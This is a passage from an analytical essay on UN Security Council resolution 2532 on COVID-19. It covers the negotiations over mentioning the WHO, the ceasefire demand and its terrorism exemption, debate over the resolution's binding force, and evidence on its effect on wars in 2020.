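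The final bargain was close to the one the United States had proposed at the end of April, when it offered to drop the mention of transparency if the text did not mention the WHO. China got one extra line, a reference to a resolution that the General Assembly had adopted three weeks before France and Tunisia presented their merged draft. The wording that ended the deadlock had therefore been available for almost all of it, but the two governments might not have accepted it in April, when the dispute over the WHO was new and neither had yet suffered much from it.

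### Russia's objection and the vote

On the night of Sunday 28 June, the penholders put the draft in blue without a silence procedure. They had good reason to skip this step, because in May it had allowed the United States to stop the text without voting against it.

Russia then objected to a one-word change. Earlier drafts had the Council "welcoming" all the efforts and measures that the Secretary-General had proposed for countries in conflict, which could be read to include his March suggestion about sanctions. At the request of the United States, the penholders had replaced "welcoming" with "recognizing", so that the Council would take note of his proposals without approving of them. Russia said it would submit amendments by the morning of 30 June but sent none, and the 24-hour written vote opened at 11 a.m.

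All fifteen members voted in favour, as the UN Security Council (2020) recorded in a letter the next day. Christoph Heusgen, the German ambassador, announced the result on the first day of his country's presidency of the Council. In UN News' *Stalled Security Council resolution adopted, backing UN’s global humanitarian ceasefire call* (2020), he calls the vote "a very strong signal of unity".

China and the United States were less harmonious when they explained their votes. The United States supported the resolution but regretted that it lacked "crucial language to emphasise transparency and data-sharing", according to The National's *UN Security Council backs call for coronavirus truce after months of talks*. Zhang Jun, China's ambassador, admitted that the Council "should have responded immediately" to Guterres's appeal, and said that "some country" had politicised the process. He also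 called the adoption "a victory of multilateralism", according to the Belt and Road Portal's *Security Council resolution on COVID-19 is victory of multilateralism -- Chinese envoy* (2020), and complained that one member had insisted on a "unilateral stance".

Each government had blocked the wording it most disliked but failed to get the wording it wanted. The resolution contains neither the name of the WHO nor the word "transparency", as the American radio network Michigan Public (2020) noted that day. China did slightly better because it also got the indirect reference to the WHO.

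### The pandemic during the delay

The WHO had counted about 118,000 cases and 4,000 deaths when it announced the pandemic on 11 March. Its report of 30 June, the day voting opened, listed 10,185,374 cases and 503,862 deaths. The Council adopted the resolution 112 days after the pandemic announcement (UN News says 111) and 153 days after the WHO declared an emergency on 30 January. For Ebola in 2014, the Council took 41 days from the emergency declaration.

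| Date in 2020 | Stage of the Council's work | Deaths worldwide | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | No draft yet | about 4,000 | WHO |
| End of March | French and Tunisian drafts still separate | 34,000 | Council on Foreign Relations |
| 8 May | United States breaks silence | over 270,000 | South China Morning Post |
| 19 May | Estonian-German text going nowhere | nearly 320,000 | International Rescue Committee |
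| 30 June | Voting opens | 503,862 | UN News |

Roughly 230,000 of these deaths, a little under half, came after the United States broke silence on 8 May. It would be wrong to blame the Council for them, because the resolution was about wars and governments did not need it to fight the virus at home. About half of recorded cases and deaths were in the Americas, and by early May more than a quarter of the world's dead were in the United States, where no ceasefire would have helped. The figures are better evidence of how slowly the Council acted in an emergency, since the death toll rose from thousands to half a million while its members argued over how to refer to the WHO.

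The United States gave formal notice of its withdrawal from the WHO on 6 July 2020, five days after the vote, but President Joe Biden reversed the decision when he took office in January 2021. Trump began a second withdrawal in January 2025, again citing the agency's handling of COVID-19, and the United States completed it on 22 January 2026, according to the CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). China now owes the largest share of the WHO's membership dues, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026).

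## What resolution 2532 says and what legal force it has

Resolution 2532 has eleven preambular paragraphs and eight operative ones. The first three operative paragraphs cover the ceasefire, and three of the other five are requests to the Secretary-General. Pobjie (2021), in *COVID-19 and the Scope of the UN Security Council's Mandate*, describes it as the first resolution in which the Council demanded a general ceasefire in conflicts across the globe. That is roughly right, but the Council used a stronger verb for some wars than for the rest and exempted a good deal of the fighting at the time.

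### The demand and the 90-day pause

In paragraph 1 of resolution 2532, the UN Security Council demanded "a general and immediate cessation of hostilities in all situations on its agenda". In 2020 that agenda included the wars in Syria, Yemen, Libya, Afghanistan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The paragraph has no time limit and does not name anyone who has to obey it.

In paragraph 2, the Council called upon "all parties to armed conflicts" to begin a humanitarian pause of at least 90 consecutive days. Unlike paragraph 1, this call is not limited to situations on the Council's agenda. On a plain reading, it therefore covers every war, including those the Council had never taken up, such as the Philippine government's war with communist rebels.

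Both paragraphs applied in Yemen. A party that had already stopped fighting for good would not also need to pause for 90 days, so the pause probably made most sense as a fallback for parties that would not agree to a full ceasefire.

The Council had demanded "a durable humanitarian pause" of at least 30 days in Syria in February 2018, in resolution 2401, so Pavone is mistaken in writing that it had never asked for a humanitarian pause in a conflict before resolution 2532. In 2020 the Council asked for the first time for a pause in every war at once.

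The resolution sets no start date for the 90 days beyond the word "immediately". If they ran from the adoption on 1 July, they ended on 28 September. Villarreal (2021), in *The Security Council and COVID-19*, treats them as a single period that ran from adoption and then expired. But the wording also fits a separate 90 days for each war, starting whenever the parties stopped fighting. That reading would have been more useful to a mediator, since a group that agreed to stop fighting in October could still have complied.

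### The exemption for fighting terrorists

In paragraph 3, members affirmed that the ceasefire and the pause did not apply to military operations against ISIL (Islamic State), Al Qaeda or Al Nusra Front, which began as Al Qaeda's branch in Syria. They also exempted operations against anyone "associated with" Al Qaeda or ISIL, and against "other terrorist groups, which have been designated by the Security Council".

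Russia and the United States had wanted an exemption for counter-terrorism operations since the spring. According to International Crisis Group, the United Kingdom also would not sign a text that limited its counter-terrorism operations. The United States Institute of Peace called the resulting exemption "a clear carveout" for Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, which had some of the worst wars on the Council's agenda.

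The exemption covers only groups that the Council has designated, so a government could not escape the ceasefire just by calling its opponents terrorists. The United States lists both the ELN in Colombia and the communist New People's Army in the Philippines as terrorist organisations, but the Council lists neither. The governments fighting them therefore could not rely on the exemption.

In other places the limit was much less clear. The Council has sanctioned the Taliban for decades, but in 2011 it separated those sanctions from the ones on Al Qaeda, and lawyers could argue about whether the Taliban counted as a designated "terrorist group". The phrase "associated with" is also ambiguous. If the words about designation apply to the whole list, an associated group is exempt only if the Council has named it. If they apply only to "other terrorist groups", a government could decide for itself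 that a local militia had links to Al Qaeda.

Members assigned no one to settle such questions, so in practice each government would judge its own operations. This matters most where listed and unlisted groups hold the same ground. In Idlib, in northwest Syria, the strongest armed group was Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which the Council had listed as another name for Al Nusra Front. It shared the area with other rebels and many civilians. The Syrian government or Russia could describe almost any attack there as an operation against a listed group.

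Resolution 2401, passed in 2018, contained almost the same exemption. After it passed, Syria and Russia continued their assault on Eastern Ghouta, a rebel-held area near Damascus, saying they were fighting terrorists, though Al Nusra's successor had only a small presence there. The diplomats who reused the wording in 2020 must have known what had happened in Eastern Ghouta, but without the exemption there would probably have been no resolution.

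The exemption is also one-sided. It covers operations against the listed groups but not by them, so under a literal reading, the Council asked ISIL to stop fighting while its enemies carried on. Nobody expected ISIL to comply, but the exemption is a more serious problem for a group that fights near a listed one, because that group cannot count on its enemy's restraint and has less reason to stop fighting.

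Council members exempted some operations from the ceasefire, but the exemption did not make those operations lawful in themselves. The laws of war still applied to them.

### The remaining paragraphs and what members left out

In paragraph 4, the Council asked the Secretary-General to help ensure that all relevant parts of the UN system sped up their response to the pandemic. In paragraph 6, it asked him to have peacekeepers support local authorities in containing the disease, and to take steps with member states to protect UN personnel. In paragraph 7, it acknowledged the role of women in the response and the pandemic's disproportionate effect on women, children, refugees, older people and people with disabilities. It called for "concrete actions" to reduce this effect. The Council used the word "decides" only in paragraph 8, where it decided to remain seized of the matter, the standard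 last line of a resolution.

In paragraph 5, Council members asked for updates on the UN's efforts against COVID-19 in countries with wars or humanitarian crises, and on the pandemic's effect on peacekeeping operations and political missions. They did not ask who was still fighting or say how often the updates should come. Commentators have misread this paragraph more often than any other. According to USIP, members asked for routine updates on how far the parties were carrying out the ceasefire, and so created "a monitoring framework for documenting the worst abusers". Pavone similarly describes a formal mechanism for monitoring the ceasefire.

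In April, Crisis Group had hoped for a resolution that set up regular reporting on ceasefires. By August, it noted more cautiously that paragraph 5 at least gave Secretary-General Guterres a "platform", which "with a bit of creativity" he could use to warn members about the pandemic's wider effects on security. If he did not want to criticise particular states in writing, he could do so orally in closed meetings. This is a fair reading of the paragraph, which left all of this to his initiative.

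On 9 September 2020, Mark Lowcock, the UN's humanitarian chief, briefed the Council on the resolution's implementation, according to the United Nations' *Weakest, Most Fragile States Will Be Those Worst Affected by COVID-19*. He and senior peacekeeping officials warned that the pandemic could erode peace and push more countries onto the Council's agenda.

Council members also set no penalty for ignoring the ceasefire. They did not threaten sanctions or even say they would consider "further measures", a phrase the Council often uses as a mild warning. Villarreal points out that it was unclear what should happen if parties disregarded the 90-day pause, beyond further calls to respect it.

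The resolution also places no duties on states about the disease itself. It does not mention sharing data, keeping borders open, or supplying tests, medicines and vaccines. The WHO is missing from the text because of the deadlock, and so are its International Health Regulations. The preamble gives the "key coordinating role" to the United Nations as a whole.

### Comparison with the Ebola resolution

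Some sentences in resolution 2532 closely follow resolution 2177, on Ebola. In that 2014 resolution, the Council asked the Secretary-General to help ensure that UN bodies, "including the WHO", accelerated their response. Paragraph 4 of resolution 2532 is nearly the same but replaces the WHO with "UN Country Teams", the UN's staff in each country.

| | Resolution 2177 (Ebola, 2014) | Resolution 2532 (COVID-19, 2020) |
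|---|---|---|
| Finding on the disease | Outbreak "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" | Pandemic "is likely to endanger" international peace and security |
| Verb that introduces the finding | "Determining" | "Considering" |
| WHO | "Central role"; encouraged to strengthen its technical leadership | Not named |
| International Health Regulations | States urged to implement temporary recommendations | Not mentioned |
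| Requests to states about the disease | Lift general travel restrictions, let aid through, send medical staff and field hospitals | None specific to disease control |
| Fighting | No ceasefire call | Demand for a ceasefire and call for a 90-day pause |
| Strongest operative verb | "Urges" | "Demands" |

Resolution 2177, the 2014 resolution on Ebola, is mostly a list of practical requests to governments, while resolution 2532 is mostly about armed conflict. Resolution 2532 makes a weaker finding about the disease than resolution 2177 did, but its main request is stronger than anything in the earlier text. Lawyers disagree about its legal force largely because of this combination.

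### Whether the ceasefire demand was binding

The Security Council did not specify in resolution 2532 which part of the UN Charter it was acting under, so lawyers have had to work out whether the demand in paragraph 1 was a "decision" that states must carry out under Article 25.

Pavone thinks resolution 2532 was not binding. Its phrase "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security" comes word for word from Article 33, at the start of Chapter VI of the UN Charter. He concludes that the Council was acting under Article 36 in the same chapter, which lets it make recommendations, and that belligerents were therefore free to ignore the resolution.

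The choice of phrase shows that members avoided stronger wording that was available to them. They evidently adapted the sentence from the Ebola resolution, but they changed both "determining", the verb in Article 39, and "constitutes a threat". They also did not use "may constitute a threat", which Estonia had proposed in March, or "significant threat", which Guterres had used in April.

The rest of the resolution is harder to fit into Article 36. That article is about recommending ways to settle a dispute, and members did not recommend a settlement of any war. Pavone also cites the verb "demands" as a sign that the text is only a recommendation, which is strange because "demands" is about the strongest verb the Council has.

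The demand can reasonably be read instead as a provisional measure under Article 40, which is in Chapter VII. On this view, the operative paragraphs matter more than the preamble because they state what the Council wants done, so a resolution with a preamble in the language of Chapter VI can still contain a Chapter VII measure.

The Council normally needs to make an Article 39 finding before acting under Article 40, and it carefully avoided making one in resolution 2532. It had already made such findings about many of the wars on its agenda, including the one in the Congo, which could support the Article 40 reading for those wars. But members did not refer to the earlier findings in 2020, and the resolution's demand covered every situation on the agenda, whether or not the Council had made a finding about it.

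Pobjie avoids this problem by arguing that the Council does not need Chapter VII to bind states. Her argument starts from Article 24(1), in which states gave the Council primary responsibility for international peace and security. Most lawyers treat this as a general introduction to the powers listed later in the Charter. Pobjie argues that it is itself the Council's mandate and a source of powers, in these steps:

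- A "threat to the peace" under Article 39 is a narrower category than a danger to "international peace and security" under Article 24(1). Every threat to the peace belongs to the broader category, but not the other way round.
- The International Court of Justice held in 1971 that the specific powers listed in Article 24(2) do not exclude implied ones. The Council can therefore do what it needs to do to carry out its responsibility.
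- In the same opinion, the Court held that Article 25 covers the Council's decisions in general and not only enforcement under Chapter VII.
- So when something endangers international peace and security, the Council can issue binding demands about it. Without an Article 39 finding it cannot go on to impose sanctions or authorise force.

The argument explains how the Council could bind states in resolution 2532, but not whether it did. Pobjie calls it "possible though unclear" that the ceasefire and the pause were binding. She thinks members probably acted either under Article 36, in which case the two measures were not binding, or under Article 24(1), in which case they may have been.

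The first step is the weakest, because the Council has not kept the two categories separate. Pobjie notes that in resolutions on Somalia, Rwanda and Haiti, the Council found a "threat to international peace and security" and still used Chapter VII. She suggests that diplomats, who are usually not lawyers, may choose such words as a compromise, or may deliberately leave the legal basis vague when they disagree about it. If so, it is risky to rely heavily on the difference in wording, and the Ebola finding may have been closer to an Article 39 finding than she allows.

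Her account would still matter for later crises even if paragraph 1 did not bind anyone. She expects the meaning of "international peace and security" to keep widening as new dangers appear, including dangers from advances in technology. She also thinks states may resist the word "endanger" less than "threat to the peace", because "endanger" does not give the Council grounds for sanctions. The Council could then act on a new kind of danger more easily, though with weaker measures.

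### What the choice of verb suggests

The Court's 1971 test for binding force is hard to apply here because members invoked no Charter provision. They also negotiated in private, and the published accounts of those talks cover the WHO and sanctions, not whether the ceasefire should be binding. Public statements do not help much either. The Russian Mission to the UN's *Explanation of Vote on a draft resolution on COVID-19* calls the text "a document of an exceptional importance", which could describe a binding resolution or a symbolic one.

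The remaining question is whether the wording of resolution 2532 makes it binding. The same issue came up in March 2024, when the Council adopted resolution 2728 demanding a ceasefire in Gaza for the month of Ramadan. The United States, which abstained, called the resolution non-binding. South Korea's representative also questioned its legal force, because the text did not use the word "decide" or invoke Chapter VII.

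In *Why Today's UN Security Council Resolution Demanding an Immediate Ceasefire* (2024), a Verfassungsblog commentary, the legal scholar Hannah Birkenkötter argues that both governments were wrong. The Council can decide to set up a peacekeeping mission, but it cannot decide that a ceasefire exists, because only the people fighting can stop, so "demands" is the natural verb for ordering them to do so. She adds that in 1971 the Court treated even some paragraphs beginning "calls upon" as binding, including one calling for South Africa to withdraw from Namibia.

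This argument applies fairly well to paragraph 1 of resolution 2532, but less well to the 90-day pause in paragraph 2. It does weaken the rule of thumb that "calls upon" only ever introduces a recommendation. However, members used "demands" in paragraph 1 and "calls upon" in paragraph 2, probably because they meant the pause to be the weaker request.

The exemption adds only weak evidence that governments took the demand seriously. They would not need an exception to something they were free to ignore, but they applied the same exception to the pause, and a government might want one simply to avoid the embarrassment of fighting on after voting for a ceasefire.

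It is also unclear whom the resolution bound. Article 25 applies to UN member states, but many of the parties in these wars were armed groups. Birkenkötter cites the Court's later opinion on Kosovo, where the judges said that one must establish in each case whom the Council intended to bind. In the Gaza resolution, the demand to release hostages was plainly meant for Hamas. The stronger paragraph of resolution 2532 has no named addressee, though the weaker one is addressed to "all parties".

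On balance, paragraph 1 can reasonably be read as binding on states fighting in wars on the Council's agenda, though the case is weaker for armed groups. The pause in paragraph 2 was probably a recommendation. A government that wanted to keep fighting would have had respectable arguments that neither paragraph was binding. Even if paragraph 1 was binding, the Council would have needed another vote, subject to the veto, to respond to a breach.

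### The "missed opportunity" criticism

Pavone calls the resolution a missed opportunity. He argues that the Council should have found that COVID-19 was a threat to the peace, ordered a ceasefire under Article 40 and threatened sanctions or force against those who ignored it. He takes low compliance with the resolution as a sign that these measures would have worked better.

He is right that members could have written a clearer text. A reference to Chapter VII would have settled most of the argument about binding force, and a sentence about "further measures" would have taken little space. But low compliance with a weak demand is poor evidence that fighters would have obeyed a stronger one, since they often ignore plainly binding ceasefires. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had also insisted on freedom for their own operations, so it is doubtful that they would have agreed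 to threaten others with sanctions.

Pavone's comparison with Ebola has a similar problem. He calls resolution 2532 a step back from resolution 2177, in which the Council acted as a "global health keeper". But he accepts that the Council imposed no coercive measures in 2014, and he wonders whether Chapter VII suits a disease outbreak. The Ebola resolution was more useful to health workers because of its practical requests and the money and staff that governments sent, not because of its legal force.

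Villarreal makes a different criticism. He distinguishes diseases that the Council treats as threats in themselves, as it did Ebola in West Africa, from diseases that concern it because they spread in places already at war. He puts COVID-19 in the second group. The operative paragraphs and the parts of the preamble about conflict support his reading. The finding on the pandemic fits it less well, because there the Council cited the pandemic's "unprecedented extent" and did not mention war.

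He doubts that treating COVID-19 as a threat in itself would have brought major benefits, because it was unclear what the Council could do about the disease as a whole. He also warns that binding measures risk being "myopic" if members adopt them without medical advice. This is a good reason to consult the WHO before ordering states to close borders or share vaccines. The warning applies less to resolution 2532, which contains no such orders.

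Pavone sees a possible advantage in the resolution not mentioning the WHO, since the agency could manage the health response while the Council dealt with the pandemic's effects on wars. That would be a sensible division of work, but it is not why members left the WHO out. They could have named the agency and still left the health response to it, as they did in 2014.

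## July 2020 to 2022: what the ceasefire call changed in the wars

When the Council adopted resolution 2532, most of the ceasefires that had followed Guterres's appeal were already over. On 2 July, the day after the vote, he told members that the early results had "since expired or in some cases broken down", according to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 8 July 2020 from the President of the Security Council* (2020). Whatever effect the appeal had therefore came mostly between late March and May, before the resolution. There is fairly good evidence that the appeal had a small, brief effect, but almost none that the resolution had any.

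### The first seven weeks

*Call Unanswered* (2020), published on 13 May by ACLED, a research organisation that records political violence around the world event by event, covered the 43 countries with at least 50 reported events of organised violence that year. In ten of them, at least one party had welcomed the appeal, declared a ceasefire or agreed one with an opponent. ACLED put Libya and Thailand in a separate group because armed groups there had moved towards ceasefires without responding to the UN. In the other 31 countries no party had taken any step, and organised violence had increased in many of them, including Mexico, Iraq and Mozambique.

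Even ten is a generous count, since a statement of support was enough to qualify. Ukraine's president welcomed the appeal on 24 March. Russia's foreign ministry endorsed it the same day but left Ukraine off its list of conflicts, and violations of the existing ceasefire in Ukraine continued. In Myanmar, the army designated the Arakan Army, a rebel group, as terrorists on the day of the appeal. The ceasefire the army declared in May excluded Rakhine State, where it was fighting that group. Maoist rebels in India gave the government five days to answer their ceasefire offer, got no answer, and kept fighting at about the same rate as before.

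Where violence fell, ACLED often found an explanation other than the ceasefire call. Ceasefire violations in Ukraine dropped sharply in the week of 12 April, when the two sides were exchanging prisoners. In southern Thailand, ACLED recorded no separatist violence between 20 March and 29 April. But the main separatist group announced its pause only on 3 April, two weeks into the lull, and did not mention the UN.

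The war in Yemen shows how hard it can be to tell whether a ceasefire offer is sincere or tactical. The Saudi-led coalition declared a two-week ceasefire on 9 April and later extended it. The Houthi rebels refused to join unless the coalition lifted its blockade, and monitors counted hundreds of air strikes while the ceasefire was supposedly in force. According to Gowan in International Crisis Group's *What's Happened to the UN Secretary-General's COVID-19 Ceasefire Call?* (2020), the Saudi offer looked to the Houthis like "a bit of a sham". The UN had been working on a fuller plan that included confidence-building steps by both sides, and the Saudi offer left those steps out.

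### Colombia and the Philippines

Colombia probably had the most successful of the early ceasefires. On 29 March the ELN announced a one-month ceasefire from 1 April. It called this an "active ceasefire", meaning that it would still defend itself against the army, paramilitaries and drug gangs. ACLED recorded only one violent event involving the ELN in April, a battle with the Gulf Clan, a criminal group.

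Other factors besides the appeal also pushed the ELN towards a pause. The government had just appointed two former ELN members as peace mediators, and Colombian unions and civil society groups had asked armed groups for a ceasefire before Guterres did. Still, the ELN presented its ceasefire as a response to the pandemic, and it observed the ceasefire as promised.

The ELN did not renew its ceasefire, because the two sides could not agree on terms. The government asked for a permanent ceasefire, but the ELN wanted extensive political talks first, which the government was unwilling to offer. However, according to Wise, Badanjak and colleagues in *Pandemic Pauses*, the ELN followed its ceasefire with a promise not to strike first, which was much the same commitment.

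In the Philippines, the government suspended operations against the communist New People's Army on 18 March. ACLED describes this as a response to Guterres's appeal, but he made the appeal five days later. The rebels did respond to it, declaring their own ceasefire on 26 March by ACLED's dating. Clashes fell in the week of 22 March, then rose every week afterwards. By the week of 19 April they were at their highest level of the year.

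Gowan explains that the two ceasefires overlapped but never became a joint ceasefire. The sides had not agreed on lines, terms or a way to resolve incidents. Soldiers and rebels ran into each other by accident and fought, and each side blamed the other. On 16 April the rebels extended their ceasefire to the end of the month, but the government cited continued attacks and let its own lapse. Wise and colleagues record that the rebels resumed operations after 26 days.

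A ceasefire by one disciplined group did more to reduce violence than two simultaneous but uncoordinated ceasefires in the Philippines. Mediators would normally have helped the Philippine parties turn their declarations into an agreement. The pandemic had given fighters a reason to stop, but in April 2020 it also kept many mediators in lockdown and unable to travel.

### Counting the ceasefires

Early counts of ceasefires were optimistic. On 17 April 2020, Rustad, Sagård and colleagues wrote in *Ceasefires in the Time of COVID-19* that the appeal had already led to ceasefires in more than twelve countries, including Afghanistan. But the Taliban had said only that they would stop fighting in areas they controlled if the virus broke out there. When news reports called this a ceasefire, the Taliban denied having offered one.

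Researchers at the University of Edinburgh and several partner institutes ran the tracker that provides the most complete record. For March 2020 to March 2021, Wise and colleagues counted 25 ceasefires in 17 countries, treating Armenia and Azerbaijan as one country. They included one-sided declarations, even those in which a group kept the right to shoot back.

| Who counted | Period | Countries | What counted |
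|---|---|---|---|
| Guterres | To 3 April 2020 | 11 | Parties that had accepted the appeal |
| Rustad and colleagues | To 17 April 2020 | More than 12 | Ceasefires they attributed to the appeal |
| ACLED | To 13 May 2020 | 10 of 43 | Any welcome for the appeal, or any ceasefire |
| Wise and colleagues | March 2020 to March 2021 | 17 | Any declared ceasefire, whatever the reason |

Only 12 of the 25 ceasefires mentioned COVID-19, and some of the others merely extended ceasefires that were about to expire. Armed groups responded more often than governments, which Wise and colleagues attribute partly to their greater need for recognition. A small rebel group gives up very little by answering a famous UN appeal, and may gain attention from governments that normally ignore it. Answering can also let a group test the enemy's intentions, or give a losing group a dignified way to stop fighting.

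Only six of the 25 were agreements between two or more parties, and the appeal played little visible part in them. Communities in Benue state, Nigeria, mentioned COVID-19 in theirs, but mediators had been working with them since before the pandemic. Ukraine's July ceasefire came out of long-running talks and did not cite the virus. Two were truces between Armenia and Azerbaijan in a war over Nagorno-Karabakh that began on 27 September 2020. If the Council's 90-day pause ran from the day of adoption, the war began one day before the pause was due to end. The other two were in Libya and Yemen.

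Wise and colleagues could not say whether 25 was a high number, because by March 2021 nobody had published a global record of informal ceasefires in earlier years. An older Edinburgh database went back to 1990 but covered only formal agreements, so it would have missed the many 2020 ceasefires that were statements to the media. Comparing the two would have made 2020 look exceptional merely because the researchers had included informal ceasefires.

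*Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022), by a team from ETH Zurich and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, lists 2,202 ceasefires in civil wars from 1989 to 2020, or about 69 a year. They range from verbal arrangements to detailed written agreements. The two teams evidently counted in different ways, so comparing this average with the tracker's 25 doesn't show that 2020 was a poor year for ceasefires. The new dataset does show that ceasefires are common. The Philippines alone had 157, or about five a year, according to *Examining why parties in conflict cease fighting* (Elhardt, 2022), so a truce there in any given spring is weak evidence of UN influence.

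### Whether the appeal caused any of them

The same team used its dataset to test the appeal directly. *Costs and Cover* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) starts from the premise that declaring a ceasefire has costs. Supporters may see it as weakness, and a government may seem to be recognising its enemy. The paper argues that leaders accept these costs more easily when they have "political cover", a respectable outside reason to stop. In Elhardt's example from El Salvador, the FMLN guerrillas described their willingness to lay down arms as a concession to the mediator, the UN Secretary-General. The 2020 appeal offered such cover to every party in every war at once.

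To test the idea, Clayton and colleagues modelled when ceasefires began between 1989 and 2020. They studied "dyads", each a government paired with one rebel group, and gave each dyad its own fixed effect so that it was compared with itself at different times. Lasting differences between wars, such as terrain or the cause of the conflict, therefore cannot produce the result. The other variables included combatant and civilian deaths, the age of the conflict, foreign support and mediation.

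Peace Science Digest's *Costs and Considerations for Meaningful Ceasefires* summarizes a study that found a significant increase in ceasefires in the month of the appeal. This is better evidence than any of the counts because the study compares March 2020 with three decades of other months in the same wars.

It is still hard to credit the appeal with the whole increase. The WHO had called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, governments were imposing lockdowns, and the head of the African Union's Commission made his own ceasefire appeal on 27 March. These events came in the same month as the appeal and affected most wars at about the same time, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the appeal from that of fear of the virus. A count by calendar month would also include the Philippine government's truce, which came before the appeal.

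The study's other tests of political cover had mixed results. Mediation made a ceasefire modestly more likely. Ceasefires were more common around Christmas, but not around Eid al-Fitr, the feast at the end of Ramadan. The idea seems reasonable, but it is not a strong general rule. The study also covers only declarations, so a ceasefire that the parties broke the next morning counts the same as one that held for a year.

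### What the July resolution added

A month after the vote, International Crisis Group judged that the practical effects of resolution 2532 had been "all but nil". It found only one conflict party, again the ELN, that had explicitly cited the resolution in offering to suspend hostilities. The Colombian government turned the offer down.

Wise and colleagues judge the resolution a little more favourably, writing that it "did initially reinject momentum". Their data give this limited support, since the number of ceasefires and related events fell over the summer. Two truces from the weeks after the vote could easily be taken for results of the resolution: the July agreement in Ukraine and the three-day ceasefire that the Taliban announced on 28 July for the Muslim feast of Eid al-Adha, which the Afghan government matched. But Afghan parties had also paused fighting for Eid in 2018, before the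 pandemic and the resolution.

Council members continued to discuss the subject. At a ministerial debate that Germany organised on 2 July, Guterres said that 180 member states and more than 20 armed movements and other entities had endorsed his appeal. Peter Maurer, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, called the resolution "a chance to reset" and said that there were about 100 armed conflicts in the world, with more than 100 armed groups as parties. By these figures, perhaps a fifth of the armed groups had even endorsed the appeal.

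At a second debate, on 12 August, former Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon said of the delay that "valuable months were wasted in arguments over the details of the text", as Security Council Report's *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020) records. By then no member still questioned whether the pandemic belonged on the Council's agenda, as China and South Africa had in March. South Africa even stressed the pandemic's social and economic effects, which it had earlier wanted to leave to other UN bodies.

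France and Tunisia, the penholders, then requested a briefing on how the resolution was being carried out, according to Security Council Report's *Videoconference on COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020). The briefing took place on 9 September, and the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 11 September 2020 from the President of the Security Council* (2020) contains the full statements. Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's political chief, said that many of the first truces had expired, "resulting in little improvement on the ground". She said that, "contrary to our expectations", her department had not seen COVID-19 significantly change a number of wars, and that some had got worse, largely for other reasons. Jean-Pierre Lacroix, the head of peacekeeping, said that threats to civilians had not decreased in six months, particularly in Mali, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

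Results were better on the resolution's less ambitious requests, about the work of peacekeepers and the safety of UN staff. Lacroix reported 1,049 cases and 18 deaths among more than 100,000 people in field missions. In Somalia the UN had supplied buildings for isolating patients and, with the WHO, a testing laboratory. But UN missions had started this work in the spring without waiting for the Council, so little of it was due to the resolution.

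### What the death toll can show

On 23 September, ten aid and human rights organisations, including Save the Children and Oxfam America, asked the Council to renew its call for at least another 90 days. Their joint statement, published by the International Rescue Committee (2020), put the number of people killed in conflict since the resolution at 21,347 or more, including more than 5,800 civilians whom fighters had directly targeted. The statement describes the resolution as adopted "some 90 days ago", but according to its footnote the ACLED figures cover the 74 days from 1 July to 12 September, an average of nearly 290 deaths a day.

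The 21,347 deaths prove that there was no global ceasefire. They do not show whether the resolution made any difference, because that depends on how many people would have died without it. The organisations gave no figure for an earlier period, and even if deaths had fallen, the fall could have had other causes.

The *Global Humanitarian Overview 2021*, published by the UN's humanitarian office (OCHA), cites reports of a 58 per cent drop in civilian harm from explosive weapons in 2020 compared with 2019. Air strikes fell from 554 incidents between April and July 2019 to 160 in the same months of 2020. These figures are not clear evidence that the ceasefire appeal worked, because OCHA links the drop to measures to contain the pandemic. It was unsure whether the drop would last once governments lifted those measures.

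In *The Effect of the Covid-19 Pandemic on Global Armed Conflict*, Mehrl and Thurner used a difference-in-differences design to compare changes in fighting where the virus had arrived with changes over the same period where it had not. They found no effect worldwide, but fighting decreased in the Caucasus and Southeast Asia after the first reported cases, while lockdowns intensified it in the Middle East. These effects were short-term, and the Caucasus had a full-scale war in autumn 2020.

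This method works for the virus, which reached different places at different times, but it would not work for the appeal or the resolution, each of which applied everywhere at once and so left no unaffected wars for comparison. *When Covid‐19 meets conflict* reviews other early research, which seemed to point to an increase in conflict during the pandemic, though the link was hard to establish. In March 2023, Gowan's organisation, International Crisis Group, wrote in *The World’s Conflicts Didn’t Take a Pandemic Break* that studies had found little correlation between the spread of COVID-19 and patterns of conflict. These findings do not rule out a small effect of the resolution in a few places, but a large effect would be difficult to reconcile with them.

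### Whether the delay cost lives

In June 2020, while the Council was still deadlocked, Gowan argued that endorsing the ceasefire appeal in late March or early April would have given it more political weight and made it harder for warring parties to ignore. He thought this would have added momentum, though not brought world peace. Crisis Group had also hoped in April that a quick resolution would encourage groups that had already stopped fighting to keep to their ceasefires.

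The timing gives this argument some support. Fighters had the most reason to want a pause in late March, when many people expected the virus to devastate war zones. That reason weakened as the weeks passed without a catastrophe. An endorsement in early April would have reached fighters while they were still worried.

But the same timing limits how much of the damage can be blamed on the dispute over the WHO. The two drafts were largely complete by 14 April, the day that dispute began. The Philippine government let its truce lapse within days, and the ELN's ceasefire ended on 30 April. If the United States and China had agreed at once, the Council might have adopted a text in the second half of April, in time to influence the ELN's decision but probably too late for the Philippines. Both ceasefires had ended by 8 May, when the United States broke the silence procedure. The remaining seven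 weeks of deadlock embarrassed the Council, but few truces were left that it could have saved.

Some ceasefires were also failing because of local problems that a Security Council resolution would not have settled. In Colombia, the parties disagreed about political talks. In the Philippines, they had no way to keep their forces apart. In Cameroon, the government ignored the one separatist group that had offered to stop fighting, and the largest separatist group refused to join in. A resolution might still have made it a little more awkward to refuse a ceasefire.

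Colombia offers an imperfect test of the resolution's effect, since the ELN eventually cited it and the government still refused a ceasefire. By July the ELN's first ceasefire was long over, and the Council had spent three months showing how little its members cared. The government might have found it harder to refuse in April, when the ELN had already stopped fighting, if the whole Council had backed the request. Even then, the government would have had to grant the ELN the talks it wanted, or the ELN would have had to drop that demand.

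The disease also gave fighters less reason to stop than Guterres had expected. As Crisis Group later pointed out, COVID-19 did not kill or disable enough people to halt armies and rebel groups. The WHO had counted some 12,000 COVID-19 cases in Yemen by March 2023, surely a large underestimate, but the country had recorded over 200,000 cholera cases in 2020 alone. People who had kept fighting through cholera were unlikely to stop for a virus that seemed less dangerous to them.

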